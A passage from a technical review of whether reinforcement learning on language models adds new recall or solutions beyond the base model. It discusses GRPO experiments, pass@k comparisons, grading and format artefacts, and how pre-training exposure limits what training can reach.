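| GRPO, fresh samples every epoch | 7.69% |
| GRPO, fresh samples for every update | 10.1% |

The untrained model scored 0% by construction. A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reached 7.05% with reinforcement learning and 0.64% with supervised fine-tuning.

GRPO did 6.7 points better with fresh samples for every update than with samples drawn once (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 11.1). The smaller difference between refreshing the samples every epoch and every update could be due to chance. GRPO and rejection sampling did about equally well when both used fresh samples, so penalising wrong answers seems to have added little. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, GRPO did clearly better than rejection sampling on Natural Questions, but they drew the rejection-sampling data from the latest model only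 at the start of each training round.

Zhang and colleagues do not report whether the model learned the 731 training facts. It must have earned some rewards, or GRPO would have had nothing to learn from. But even high rewards in training would not have shown that it had learned facts it previously lacked. A response earned the full reward if an accepted answer appeared anywhere in it, and responses could be up to 10,000 tokens long, so the model might have succeeded by listing several candidates. Also, 161 of the training questions asked for a genre, which a model can often guess.

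It is also uncertain whether the training facts were absent from Qwen's training data, which is not public. Dolma is only a stand-in for that data, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that counting co-occurrences is an imperfect measure of what a model has seen. A text may also state a fact with the subject and the answer more than 100 tokens apart.

The untrained model's true success rate on the test facts was probably above the measured 0%. Three misses in a row are compatible with a success probability of up to 63%, and a fact that the model states in one attempt out of ten would be missed three times in a row 73% of the time. Retesting the untrained model would therefore probably have produced a few correct answers. As a rough check, GRPO with samples drawn once was tested on facts selected the same way and reached only 3.37%, so retesting alone is unlikely to explain the 10.1%.

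Guessing is harder to rule out. A score of 10.1% is 21 correct answers out of 208, and 62 of the test questions were about capitals, occupations, religions, sports or countries. Gekhman and colleagues class several of these question types as easy to guess, because there are few possible answers or some answers are much more common than others. A breakdown of the 21 correct answers by question type would show how many were names of composers or parents, which a model can rarely guess.

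### Format, grading errors and guessing

A model's score can rise without better recall. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, trained GPT-OSS-20B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, on TriviaQA. Scored by exact match with a reference answer, its accuracy rose by 27.1 points, from 36.5% to 63.6%. They also had another language model extract the answer from each reply, and counted the extracted answer as correct if it contained the reference. By this measure accuracy rose by only 9.9 points, from 60.1% to 70.0%, so nearly two thirds of the apparent gain came from a change in format.

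The same thing happened on Natural Questions, which was not used in training. Accuracy rose by 12.2 points with exact match and by 4.2 points after extraction. On SimpleQA the gain after extraction was 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

The gain that remains on TriviaQA seems to include real recall. Asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the untrained model reasoned its way to "Abdul Hamid", while the trained one answered "Rudyard Kipling" at once. The pretraining data for a model of this size almost certainly named Kipling as the author, so the fact was probably latent. Ma and Hewitt found no consistent improvement in the reasoning, and in many cases the trained model simply gave the right answer sooner.

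Format should matter less in Yang and colleagues' results, because their grader can accept different wordings. When they used exact match as the training reward instead, the gains on Natural Questions shrank from 13–16 points to 1–4. If the models had mainly been learning to phrase answers like the references, they should have learned this best from exact match. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to scarce rewards, since exact match also rejects correct answers that are worded differently. With so few rewards, the models may have learned little of anything, including format, so this result is only moderate evidence against the format explanation.

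The grader may also overstate the improvement. In their check of it, people reviewed 100 outputs from before training and 100 from after. The grader had accepted none of the 80 wrong answers, but it had rejected 11 correct answers from before training and 5 from after. It therefore counted 45 correct answers before training and 59 after, while the human reviewers counted 56 and 64. Trained models may phrase their answers in a way that the grader recognises more easily, but with samples this small, the difference could also be chance.

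Wrong acceptances are less of a concern. Finding zero wrong acceptances in 80 is compatible with a rate of up to 3.7%, which could explain some of the 6–13% of repaired questions but not all of them.

Increased guessing is a more serious rival explanation. A right-or-wrong reward gives nothing for "I don't know", so it favors guessing. *KARL* (2026), which proposes a reward that accounts for what a model knows, found that right-or-wrong rewards improved accuracy but eliminated abstention. If a model abstains on 30% of questions but would get a third of those right when forced to answer, ending the abstentions would raise its accuracy by 10 percentage points without any change in recall.

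This could also explain part of the pattern in the repair rates. Suppose that 13 of 128 samples are correct. If the other 115 all give the same wrong answer, training has to make the correct answer more probable than that one. If 100 of them are refusals and the rest are 15 different wrong answers, training only has to remove the refusals for the correct answer to become the most probable. Yang and colleagues asked for a single name or phrase, which should discourage refusals, but they do not report how often the untrained models refused.

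A model may also learn which answers are common for a type of question, such as "politician" for an occupation. On PopQA, supervised fine-tuning did nearly as well as reinforcement learning. For Qwen, supervised fine-tuning reached 22.1% and reinforcement learning 22.3%, and for Llama they reached 29.5% and 31.4%. Since supervised fine-tuning barely helped on Natural Questions, part of the PopQA gain may come from learning the usual answers.

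Yue and Vance separated recall from willingness to answer, using two of the three models that Yang and colleagues used. They gave "I don't know" half the reward of a correct answer. When they trained with a reference answer key, about 1.5 in 100 answers to new questions changed from wrong to right, and 1.3 changed from right to wrong. When they blocked "I don't know", the trained models' accuracy was within half a point of the untrained models'. Training mostly taught the models when to answer and hardly changed what they could recall.

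This is the best evidence against a large improvement in recall, but the two set-ups differ in ways that could explain the different results. Yue and Vance trained on 750 questions for 120 steps, while Yang and colleagues mostly used 5,000 to 10,000 questions and trained for 8 epochs. Yue and Vance also set the weight of the KL penalty to 0.2, 200 times Yang and colleagues' weight, which keeps a model much closer to where it started. Yue and Vance's questions also seem to have been easier, which probably left far fewer forgotten answers to recover. Before training, Llama scored 81 out of 100 on their PopQA questions, with refusals given half credit, whereas Yang and colleagues' Llama answered 24% of theirs correctly.

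In Yue and Vance's experiments, the form of an answer did carry over to new questions. After training with a grader that favoured long answers, Llama wrote full sentences on Natural Questions and correctly answered about a third of the questions it used to get wrong. A change of format can therefore help a model retrieve a fact, so format and recall are not always separate explanations.

### Answers a model recognises but does not produce

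Some evidence for latent facts does not depend on reinforcement learning. Gekhman and colleagues, whose classifier judges answers from a model's internal states, tested three models on about 1,700 questions each. They chose questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels because these are hard to guess. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong, so the researchers added the correct answer to the candidates. The classifier ranked that answer first for about one in six of these questions, which are the 9% of all questions mentioned earlier.

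The classifier is unlikely to rank the correct answer first by luck when there are many candidates. With 100 different wrong answers, a random ranking would do so once in 101 times. The classifier's training questions also did not include the facts in the test. Gekhman and colleagues trained it with the model's own greedy answers as correct examples and less typical samples as wrong ones, so a classifier that had merely learned to prefer probable answers would have ranked a never-sampled answer low.

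A stricter test also required the model to give the reference answer a probability below 1%, and 7.2% of the questions still met it. The amount of hidden knowledge varied widely between models. On a broader measure of how well correct answers are ranked above wrong ones, scoring answers from the internal states worked 57% better than the best method based on output probabilities for Gemma-2-9B, but only 14% better for Llama-3-8B.

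A model that can recognise an answer can't necessarily be trained to produce it. The classifier is given the question and the answer together, and the answer may trigger associations that the question alone does not. Earlier research cited by Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on "A is B" often fail when asked the reverse. A model might therefore connect an author's name with a book when given both, yet fail to name the author when given only the title.

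Ordinary sampling also fails to produce these facts. When Gekhman and colleagues used the classifier to choose among 1,000 samples, average accuracy rose from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%. It would have been 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates. A training run that draws 40 samples per question will almost never reward the missing answers directly, so the model could learn to produce them only if training on other questions carried over to these.

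A different prompt can sometimes bring out latent facts without any training. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that letting models reason before answering factual questions raised pass@k for every model and question set tested. The advantage persisted, and often grew, as the number of samples increased, whereas Yang and colleagues found that the advantage from reinforcement learning shrank with more samples. The result suggests that written reasoning helps models produce facts that they seldom give in direct answers, even over many attempts.

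Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect with medical codes. DeepSeek-V3 chose the right description of a code 54.1% of the time when it answered directly, and 71.7% of the time when prompted to recall first how the code fits into the classification system. The questions had four options, so both figures include lucky guesses, but luck alone would not produce a rise of 17.6 points. The model's parameters were the same in both cases, so it must already have held the information it needed.

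Researchers could use the classifier to test whether reinforcement learning makes latent facts easier to recall. Before training, they would run the classifier on held-out questions the model had never answered correctly. If training does make latent facts easier to recall, the trained model should answer these questions correctly much more often when the classifier had ranked the right answer first. If the new correct answers are mostly guesses, they should depend more on how many plausible answers each question has.

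## Whether trained models solve problems their base models never solve

In mathematics and programming, researchers have tested more directly whether training adds new solutions. They give the base model and the trained model hundreds or thousands of attempts at the same problems and compare which problems each solves at least once. The base model should catch up as the number of attempts grows if training only makes existing solutions more frequent, but the trained model should stay ahead on some problems if training adds new ones.

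### Base models catch up with more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared public models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models solved more problems on almost every test set. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

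They also followed a 7-billion-parameter model through a single run on 2,000 competition problems:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Pass@256 fell even on the training problems, so poor generalization to new problems can't fully explain the drop. Drawing 32 samples per problem in training instead of 8 made the drop slightly smaller, but the base model still scored higher.

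The trained models solved few problems that their base models had missed. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, one base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a block of about 50 programming problems, another trained model solved one that its base model had missed but failed on four that its base model had solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what the trained model can solve.

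Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL*, which reported new solutions after much longer training. According to *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, they argued that earlier studies had stopped after a few hundred steps, before the models had time to explore. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using GRPO with several added measures to keep its outputs varied. They also periodically replaced the reference model in the KL penalty so that the penalty would not keep pulling the policy back to its starting point.

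### Counting gains and losses

A newly solved problem cancels out one that is no longer solved in an overall pass@k score, so Wu and colleagues compared each pair of models question by question. They allowed 4,096 or 8,192 attempts per mathematics question and 1,024 or 2,048 for most others, including programming, science and factual questions.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Only by the trained model | Only by the base model | By neither |
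|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Newly solved questions made up at most 2% of any trained model's successes. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that its base model had not, but despite its long training, it failed 175 that the base model had solved. Only 9 of the 48 newly solved questions were in mathematics.

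Some of these gains and losses are due to chance. If both models solve a question once in 2,048 attempts on average, and each gets that many attempts, there is a 23% chance that only the trained model solves it and an equal chance that only the base model does. Chance therefore inflates both columns about equally. It can't explain a split of 48 to 175, but it could easily explain Phi4's split of 16 to 23.

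Wu and colleagues also tested ProRL on puzzles from Reasoning Gym, which the table leaves out. On a set of dice problems, the base model solved none with four attempts per problem, 48% with 1,024 and all of them with 8,192. The trained model solved all of them with 32. If the comparison had stopped at 1,024 attempts, about half of these problems would have looked solvable only by the trained model. On boxnet, a planning puzzle, the trained model was still ahead after 16,384 attempts, solving 49% of the problems while the base model solved 35%.

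The base model often gave Reasoning Gym answers in a form that the automatic checker rejected, such as a fraction in a different notation. ProRL, which had trained on these puzzles, generally used the expected form. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and made the checker more flexible before counting solved problems. Otherwise, the trained model would have appeared to newly solve some problems that the base model had already answered correctly in the wrong format.

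The results on factual questions follow the same pattern. On 433 SimpleQA questions, the first ProRL model gained 3 answers and lost 26. One 7-billion-parameter model gained 10 and lost 23, and the other gained 13 and lost 20. One 14-billion-parameter model gained 1 and lost 2, and the other gained 3 and lost 5. These models were trained mainly on reasoning, so the results do not contradict the gains Yang and colleagues found after training on factual questions.

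The SimpleQA counts are also sensitive to grading errors, because a language model, GPT-4.1, judged the answers. If a judge accepts one in a thousand wrong answers, a model that always answers a question wrong has an 87% chance of getting at least one answer accepted in 2,048 attempts. The real error rate may be much lower, but each model gained only a handful of facts, so a few mistakes would matter.

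### Mazes that only the trained model solved

Shen, Zhi and colleagues (2025), in *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?*, report a case where the base model did not catch up with the trained model. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct to write the moves from start to goal through a maze shown in an image. The training mazes had correct paths of one to five moves. The table gives the percentage of test mazes solved.

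| Moves in the correct path | Base, 1 attempt | Trained, 1 attempt | Base, 1,024 attempts | Trained, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 27.9 | 32 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 29.9 | 17 | 100 |
| 5 | 0 | 7.6 | 0 | 100 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 41 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 14 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that correct paths of five or more moves were effectively absent from the base model's outputs and that training created new behaviour. The base model's zero scores are real, but the size of the search cannot explain them. Each move has only four options, so a random sequence of five moves has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being correct. Guessing five-move sequences at random would solve about 63% of the five-move mazes, given 1,024 attempts at each. The base model did worse than this, which points to a systematic fault, such as stopping too early or favouring certain directions.

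With 1,024 attempts at each maze, the trained model solved 41% of the six-move mazes and 14% of the seven-move mazes, while random sequences of the right length would solve about 22% and 6%. With a single attempt, the trained model did roughly 20 to 30 times better than chance. So it had learned something that carried over to paths longer than any in training, although its successes were concentrated in a minority of the mazes.

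The model could learn from mazes it failed because the reward gave credit for each correct move before the first mistake. It also practised on shorter mazes, which the base model sometimes solved. The result therefore fits the pessimistic argument about right-or-wrong rewards, but it shows that partial credit and easier examples can help a model find solutions that its base model never produced in 1,024 attempts.

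The training also helped with navigation on real maps. On MapBench, the trained model's routes were closer to the shortest route in all nine map categories, and it did better than a model trained on the same mazes by supervised fine-tuning.

### How training loses solutions

The softmax examples showed that a common correct answer can crowd out a rare one for the same problem. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* describes how a common method can also crowd out another across different problems. The Qwen2.5-Math models solve some problems by writing code and others by reasoning in prose. Prose was initially more accurate on the training problems, and reinforcement learning gradually made the model use prose almost everywhere. But code had been more accurate on Minerva, and the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@256 there fell from 66.9% to 60.7%.

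The proposed remedy trains only on problems the model gets wrong with greedy decoding, so that easy problems can't dominate training. It also penalises the model for forgetting the base model's outputs. With it, pass@256 on Minerva rose to 71.7%. The remedy worked less consistently for a small Llama model, whose coverage stayed slightly below the base model's on two of four test sets.

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, looked for where in a solution the loss occurs. They used Countdown because a program can list every valid solution to each puzzle. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, with PPO, a predecessor of GRPO that estimates the baseline with a separate network. They then tested the model on 150 new puzzles.

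| | Base model | Step 50 | Step 275 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 28.5% |
| Pass@256 | 22.8% | 59.6% | 38.5% |
| Share of all valid solutions found in 320 answers | 9.7% | 33.7% | 11.1% |

The base model wrote fewer than 3% of its answers in a valid format, so much of the early improvement probably came from learning the format. After step 50, the model became more accurate on the first attempt but found far fewer solutions overall. The final model still solved more puzzles than the base model, so training narrowed the model compared with step 50 but not compared with where it started.

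Zhou and Li then grouped the solutions by their first number and operation. Between steps 25 and 275, the model mostly stopped beginning a varied set of valid solutions. The average token up to the first operation in these solutions became about 90 times less likely, while later tokens became only about 1.3 times less likely.

To test whether the model could still finish solutions it rarely or never produced, Zhou and Li wrote the beginning themselves, for example "Let me try: 4 *", and let the model continue. At step 275, it reached a solution of the chosen type 21% of the time, compared with 2% without this help. Choosing the remaining steps at random would succeed about 7% of the time. For 28 types of solution that the model had found at step 50 but never produced in 320 answers at step 275, it finished 53% when given the beginning. The model had therefore kept some ability to complete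 solutions that no longer appeared in its samples. A speech recogniser could lose a drink's name in the same way if it stopped choosing the first word piece but could still spell the rest.

Asking the model to use a different method hardly helped. Blending some of its later layers with their versions from training step 50 raised the share of solutions found from 11.1% to 15.2% without lowering accuracy.

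Reinforcement learning does not always cause this narrowing. Zhou and Li also tested OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Its final stage of reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 50.8% to 61.3% and pass@64 from 78.4% to 82.8%, and only slightly reduced the variety of its first calculations. A more varied starting model may protect against narrowing, but this comparison does not isolate the cause.

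*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* proposes that training first strengthens common good answers and later strengthens rarer, better ones, which could reconcile the reports of losses and gains. The expected push on an answer, p_i(r_i − r̄), shows how this could happen. Suppose a common answer earns 0.5, a rare one earns 1 and all others earn 0. Early in training, the average reward r̄ is below 0.5, so both good answers gain, and the common one gains much more. Once the model gives the common answer nearly every time, r̄ is about 0.5, so that answer gets almost no push, but the rare one still gains whenever the model samples it.

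The second stage occurs only if the rare answer gets a higher reward than the common one. With a right-or-wrong reward, two correct answers both get 1. As the common one takes over, r̄ approaches 1, so the rare one's reward is barely above average and training hardly reinforces it. The paper demonstrates the two stages in a simulation with three possible actions and unequal rewards, and argues that details of real training also create small differences between correct answers. Its account therefore fits training with graded rewards, such as Ling and Ye's, better than most training on mathematics, which uses right-or-wrong rewards.

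### Lucky answers and hidden solutions

As with factual questions, some correct answers are lucky guesses, and pass@k counts them even if the reasoning is wrong. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would answer 64% of the questions correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts, and nearly all of them in 8,192. Real models do not guess uniformly, but luck matters more as the number of attempts grows.

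Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved, to check whether they were valid. On grade-school problems, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME 2024, after leaving out one unclear case, they found one for five of the base model's six problems and four of the trained model's six. Most of the base model's rare successes in this check were therefore genuine, although the AIME sample is very small.

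Base models are also more likely to guess the right answer by luck, because their wrong answers are usually more varied. Wu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made final answers more concentrated in every comparison they made. Over a thousand attempts, a model that gives hundreds of different numbers may have a good chance of guessing the right one, while a model that repeats the same wrong number has none. Some of the problems that models stop solving after training may therefore be ones the base model solved only by guessing.

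Programming problems largely avoid this difficulty because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. On the two sets of LiveCodeBench problems, the first ProRL model gained 11 problems and lost 24. The two 7-billion-parameter models together gained 13 and lost 19, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the narrowing therefore seems real, but the mathematics results may exaggerate it.

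The sampling settings can also exclude a solution to which the model gives some probability. Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and top-p sampling at 0.95. Suppose a trained model gives one opening step a probability of 90% and another 10%. At a temperature of 0.6, these become 97.5% and 2.5%, and top-p sampling then excludes the second step and every solution that begins with it. A base model that gives the two steps probabilities of 70% and 30% keeps both under the same settings.

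More varied sampling does not seem to remove the whole difference. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were about as varied as the base model's, it still solved fewer problems at large k. In Zhou and Li's experiment, a temperature of 1.0 raised the share of solutions found from 11.1% to only 12.7%. Some of the solutions that Wu and colleagues counted as lost might still reappear with other sampling settings.

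Most of the evidence comes from open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and the largest had 32 billion. Many are Qwen models or were built from them. The counts describe these models under particular training recipes, so they do not establish a limit on what larger current systems can learn.

### When the solutions come from outside

Training on supplied solutions often has a different effect from reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues trained two copies of the same 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on the same problems, one by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions and the other by reinforcement learning with DAPO, a modified version of GRPO. On the three largest test sets, with 256 attempts per question, the fine-tuned model solved 92 questions that the base model did not and failed 45 that the base model solved. The model trained by reinforcement learning gained 43 and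 lost 107. Reinforcement learning often did better with one attempt. On Minerva, it scored 40.8% with one attempt, against 36.0% for fine-tuning, but with 256 attempts it scored 55.2% against 66.9%.

The comparison uses the same starting model and problems, but the fine-tuned model had extra information because it was shown how to solve each problem. Yue and colleagues found something similar. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning stayed well ahead of its base model at every number of attempts they tested.

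A small number of supplied solutions may help reinforcement learning expand the set of problems a model can solve. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered their average pass@256 by 0.5 points. In another version, training had three rounds. In each round, they tested which problems the model could solve in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems it solved rarely or never, and then continued with reinforcement learning. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models.

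Cai and colleagues also changed which problems the models trained on in each round, so the supplied solutions may not account for all of the improvement. A run with the same choice of problems but no supplied solutions would separate the two effects.

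## How much earlier exposure reinforcement learning needs

Worked solutions help because they contain information that the model did not produce. Pre-training supplies far more of this information, so the results of reinforcement learning may depend on how much exposure the model has already had to an item or its parts. Most developers do not publish their pre-training data, which makes this hard to measure in public models. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) therefore generated their own text and trained small models on it from scratch.

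### Familiar sums in an unfamiliar setting

Their models had 100 million parameters and were trained on 10 billion tokens of arithmetic word problems with worked solutions. A program built each problem from quantities connected by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and more operations made a problem harder. The program then put the problem into words using one of several contexts, so the same calculation could be about animals in zoos or schools in cities. A context also leaves some relations unstated, such as that the total number of animals in a zoo is the sum of the numbers of each kind.

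To test a rare context, Zhang, Neubig and Yue pre-trained models on zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations and school problems with only 2. School problems made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the pre-training data. Each model then trained with GRPO on about 200,000 problems with 2 to 20 operations, half about zoos and half about schools. In the tests, an attempt counted as correct only if every step and the final answer were right, which rules out most lucky guesses.

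With 0% or 0.1% earlier exposure to school problems, reinforcement learning did not carry over to them. With 1% exposure it did, even for problems with 20 operations, and the largest gain in pass@128 was about 60 points. The model apparently combined long calculations it had learned from zoo problems with words it had learned from short school problems. In the dispute over composing skills, this supports the view that the model must already have the component skills.

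Further experiments varied the range of school problems in pre-training and their share of the reinforcement learning data.

| School problems in pre-training | Share in reinforcement learning | Result on school problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, with 2 operations | 50% | No transfer |
| 1%, with 2 operations | 50% | Transfer up to 20 operations |
| 1%, with 2 operations | 0–1% | Little transfer |
| 1%, with 2 operations | 10% | Pass@128 up by more than 76 points |
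| 0.1%, with 2 to 20 operations | 0% | Substantial transfer |

The threshold of 1% therefore does not hold even within this study. When pre-training covered the full range of difficulty, 0.1% was enough, even without practice on school problems during reinforcement learning. When pre-training included only the simplest school problems, the model also needed that practice. About 2,000 school problems in the reinforcement learning data made little difference, but about 20,000 made a large difference.

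### Problems just out of reach

Zhang, Neubig and Yue also tested which problems are worth training on. They pre-trained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then trained it with GRPO on one of four difficulty ranges. None of the four raised pass@128 on problems with 2 to 10 operations, because the base model already solved nearly all of them within 128 attempts. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 points on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20. When the model trained on problems with 7 to 10 operations or 17 to 20, its rewards soon levelled off.

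They call the useful range of problems the model's "edge of competence". The model usually fails these problems but sometimes solves them, so many groups of attempts have the unequal rewards that GRPO needs.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue suggest that this explains why comparisons that drew many samples from base and trained models found so few new solutions. Pre-training already covers mathematics and programming well, so those tests leave little room for improvement. That could explain why gains were rare, but not why Wu and colleagues found that trained models lost more solutions than they gained.

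In practice, developers usually train on a mixture of easy and hard problems. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed such mixtures in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, using a simplified model that can already perform each step and only has to learn to chain the steps together. If each level of difficulty is only somewhat harder than the one before, success at one level makes the next learnable. If the gap between levels is large, progress stops for a long time and then resumes abruptly. Experiments with multiplication of longer and longer numbers followed this pattern, though some runs with large gaps never started improving again. The school problems ran from 2 to 20 operations without a gap, which may be why a model that had seen only the simplest ones could reach the hardest.

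Pre-training can also be too thorough for reinforcement learning to add much. Zhang, Neubig and Yue varied the share of problems with 8 to 10 operations in pre-training, then used GRPO on problems with 11 to 14. GRPO improved pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations the most, by more than 22 points, when the share was 20%. A higher share gave a better final model but a smaller gain from reinforcement learning.

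A second controlled study, *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026), used ordinary text and a larger model. The researchers saved copies of a 1-billion-parameter model as it was pre-trained on 50 billion tokens, then trained the copies with GRPO on mathematics. After 4 billion tokens of pre-training, GRPO could raise accuracy on grade-school problems from about 2% to 18%. They conclude that reinforcement learning needs much less pre-training than researchers commonly assume. However, a fifth of the pre-training text was mathematics, so the model had probably been trained on about 800 million tokens of it by then. Some runs on early copies also failed to improve, and the reported scores exclude those runs.

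Bansal and colleagues found that, on harder problems, adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning to pre-training increased the gain from reinforcement learning much more than making the model four times as large. Drawing more samples per problem did not change the final result. The base model's pass@k predicted the trained model's well, which suggests measuring it as a quick test before a long training run.

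### An extra stage of training on solutions

Mid-training is a stage between pre-training and reinforcement learning in which a model learns to predict text from a narrower range. Zhang, Neubig and Yue used mostly problems with 11 to 14 operations, including their solutions, and asked how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and reinforcement learning. They estimate the cost of reinforcement learning, expressed as an equivalent number of mid-training tokens, as

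T = (5/3) · N · r · L

where N is the number of problems, r the number of attempts at each and L the length in tokens. The factor of 5/3 covers the extra work of generating the attempts and comparing them with a reference model. With 6 attempts of 2,048 tokens, one problem costs as much as 20,480 tokens of mid-training.

First-attempt accuracy on problems with 11 to 14 operations was highest when reinforcement learning got 20% of the computation and mid-training got the rest. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, it was highest when reinforcement learning got 80%. Combining the two stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on these harder problems. But with a budget of 8.4 billion tokens or more, reinforcement learning alone had the highest pass@128 on them. Mid-training therefore helped here but wasn't essential, probably because the base model could already solve some problems with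 11 to 14 operations. A model that never solves the practice problems would depend on mid-training much more.

### What one percent would mean for a name

The 1% in the school experiment is a share of the whole pre-training mixture, or 100 million tokens. No text was longer than 2,048 tokens, so that share contained at least 49,000 school problems. Even the 0.1% share that failed contained at least 4,900.

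No rare name appears that often. To fill 1% of 10 billion tokens, a three-token name would have to appear about 33 million times. For Ling and Ye's recogniser, 1% of the training audio is 600 hours, which would take more than four million repetitions of a half-second name. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that all of Wikipedia makes up less than 0.1% of the training tokens of OLMo 2, an openly documented model. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) found that even among country names, a few, such as France, appear far more often than most in that model's training text. In *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing knowledge back to training data, 99.7% of Wikipedia's entities fall outside the most frequently linked group.

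If every name needed 1% exposure, models would know hardly any names. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues selected facts only by whether the subject and answer appeared together more than 100 times in a large collection of text, and their model learned to state some of them. There is also much more to learn in a context than in a name, because a context includes a vocabulary, a way of phrasing problems and a set of unstated relations.

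Gu and colleagues' experiment is a better guide to single facts, though it did not use reinforcement learning. They mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people into web text and trained a 70-million-parameter model on the mixture. The model memorised almost nothing when biographies made up 25% of the mixture or less, but its memorisation improved steadily above 30%. At 30%, each person accounts for about one millionth of the tokens, which is 10,000 times less than 1%.

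Even after seeing each biography about 3,000 times, the model recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 20% of the mixture. Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A small model reduces its average error most by learning common patterns in web text, and stores the biographies only when they are frequent enough for storing them to reduce the error more. A 410-million-parameter model memorised most of 1.28 million biographies once they made up 40% of the mixture, although each person accounted for only about a third of a millionth of it. A usable threshold for names would therefore depend on the size of the model and on what else it has to learn.

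Spelling matters too. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) counts how often a text mentions an entity separately from how often it uses a particular form of the name. The count for the particular form is probably more relevant to a recogniser that has to produce the right spelling.

### Coverage and the cost of finding a rare output

Theoretical work avoids the problem of counting exposures by starting from the probability that the base model gives to good outputs. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, use the coverage coefficient

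C = max over x and y of π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

where x is an input, y an output, π_ref the base model and π* the policy with the best balance between reward and the KL penalty. In the earlier example, the correct transcript had a probability of 0.001 in the base model and 96% at the optimum, so its ratio is about 960. Because C is a maximum, a single badly covered name can make it large even if the model covers every other name well.

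Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an algorithm that uses a reasonable number of reward checks needs a number of draws of at least the order of

min(C, exp(R/β))

where R is the range of the rewards and β the weight of the KL penalty. The second term is there because the penalty limits how far the optimum can raise any probability. With R = 1 and β = 0.1 the limit is a factor of about 22,000, so in the example C is the smaller of the two. The bound leaves out constant factors, so it does not mean exactly 960 draws.

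In the proof, one good response is hidden among a great many others. The algorithm can draw from the base model until the response turns up, which takes about C draws. It can also adjust the model's parameters and draw from the adjusted model, but this helps only if the adjustment points almost exactly in the right direction. Finding that direction by trial and error takes a number of draws that grows exponentially with the number of features the model uses.

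The bound applies to draws, not reward checks. Ordinary methods check every output they draw, so poor coverage increases the number of both. Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm that draws many outputs but checks rewards only for those that differ enough from ones already checked. This would save money if people graded the outputs, but the model would still have to generate them all.

The bound is consistent with the view that training on other items can help. Its proof uses a single input, so the algorithm has no easier problems to learn from, and only the last layer of the model can change. Park and colleagues' model had other number puzzles to practise on, and it learned new patterns of solution. The bound describes how hard it is to find an item when the model's other practice items give no clue to it, as with the arbitrary spelling of a brand name.

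### Why good prediction can leave out rare names

Pre-training rewards a model for predicting text well on average, so a model can score well while predicting a rare item very badly. Suppose customers order lattes 49.5% of the time, cappuccinos 49.5% and matcha 1%, and two models have learned to predict the orders.

| | True share | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
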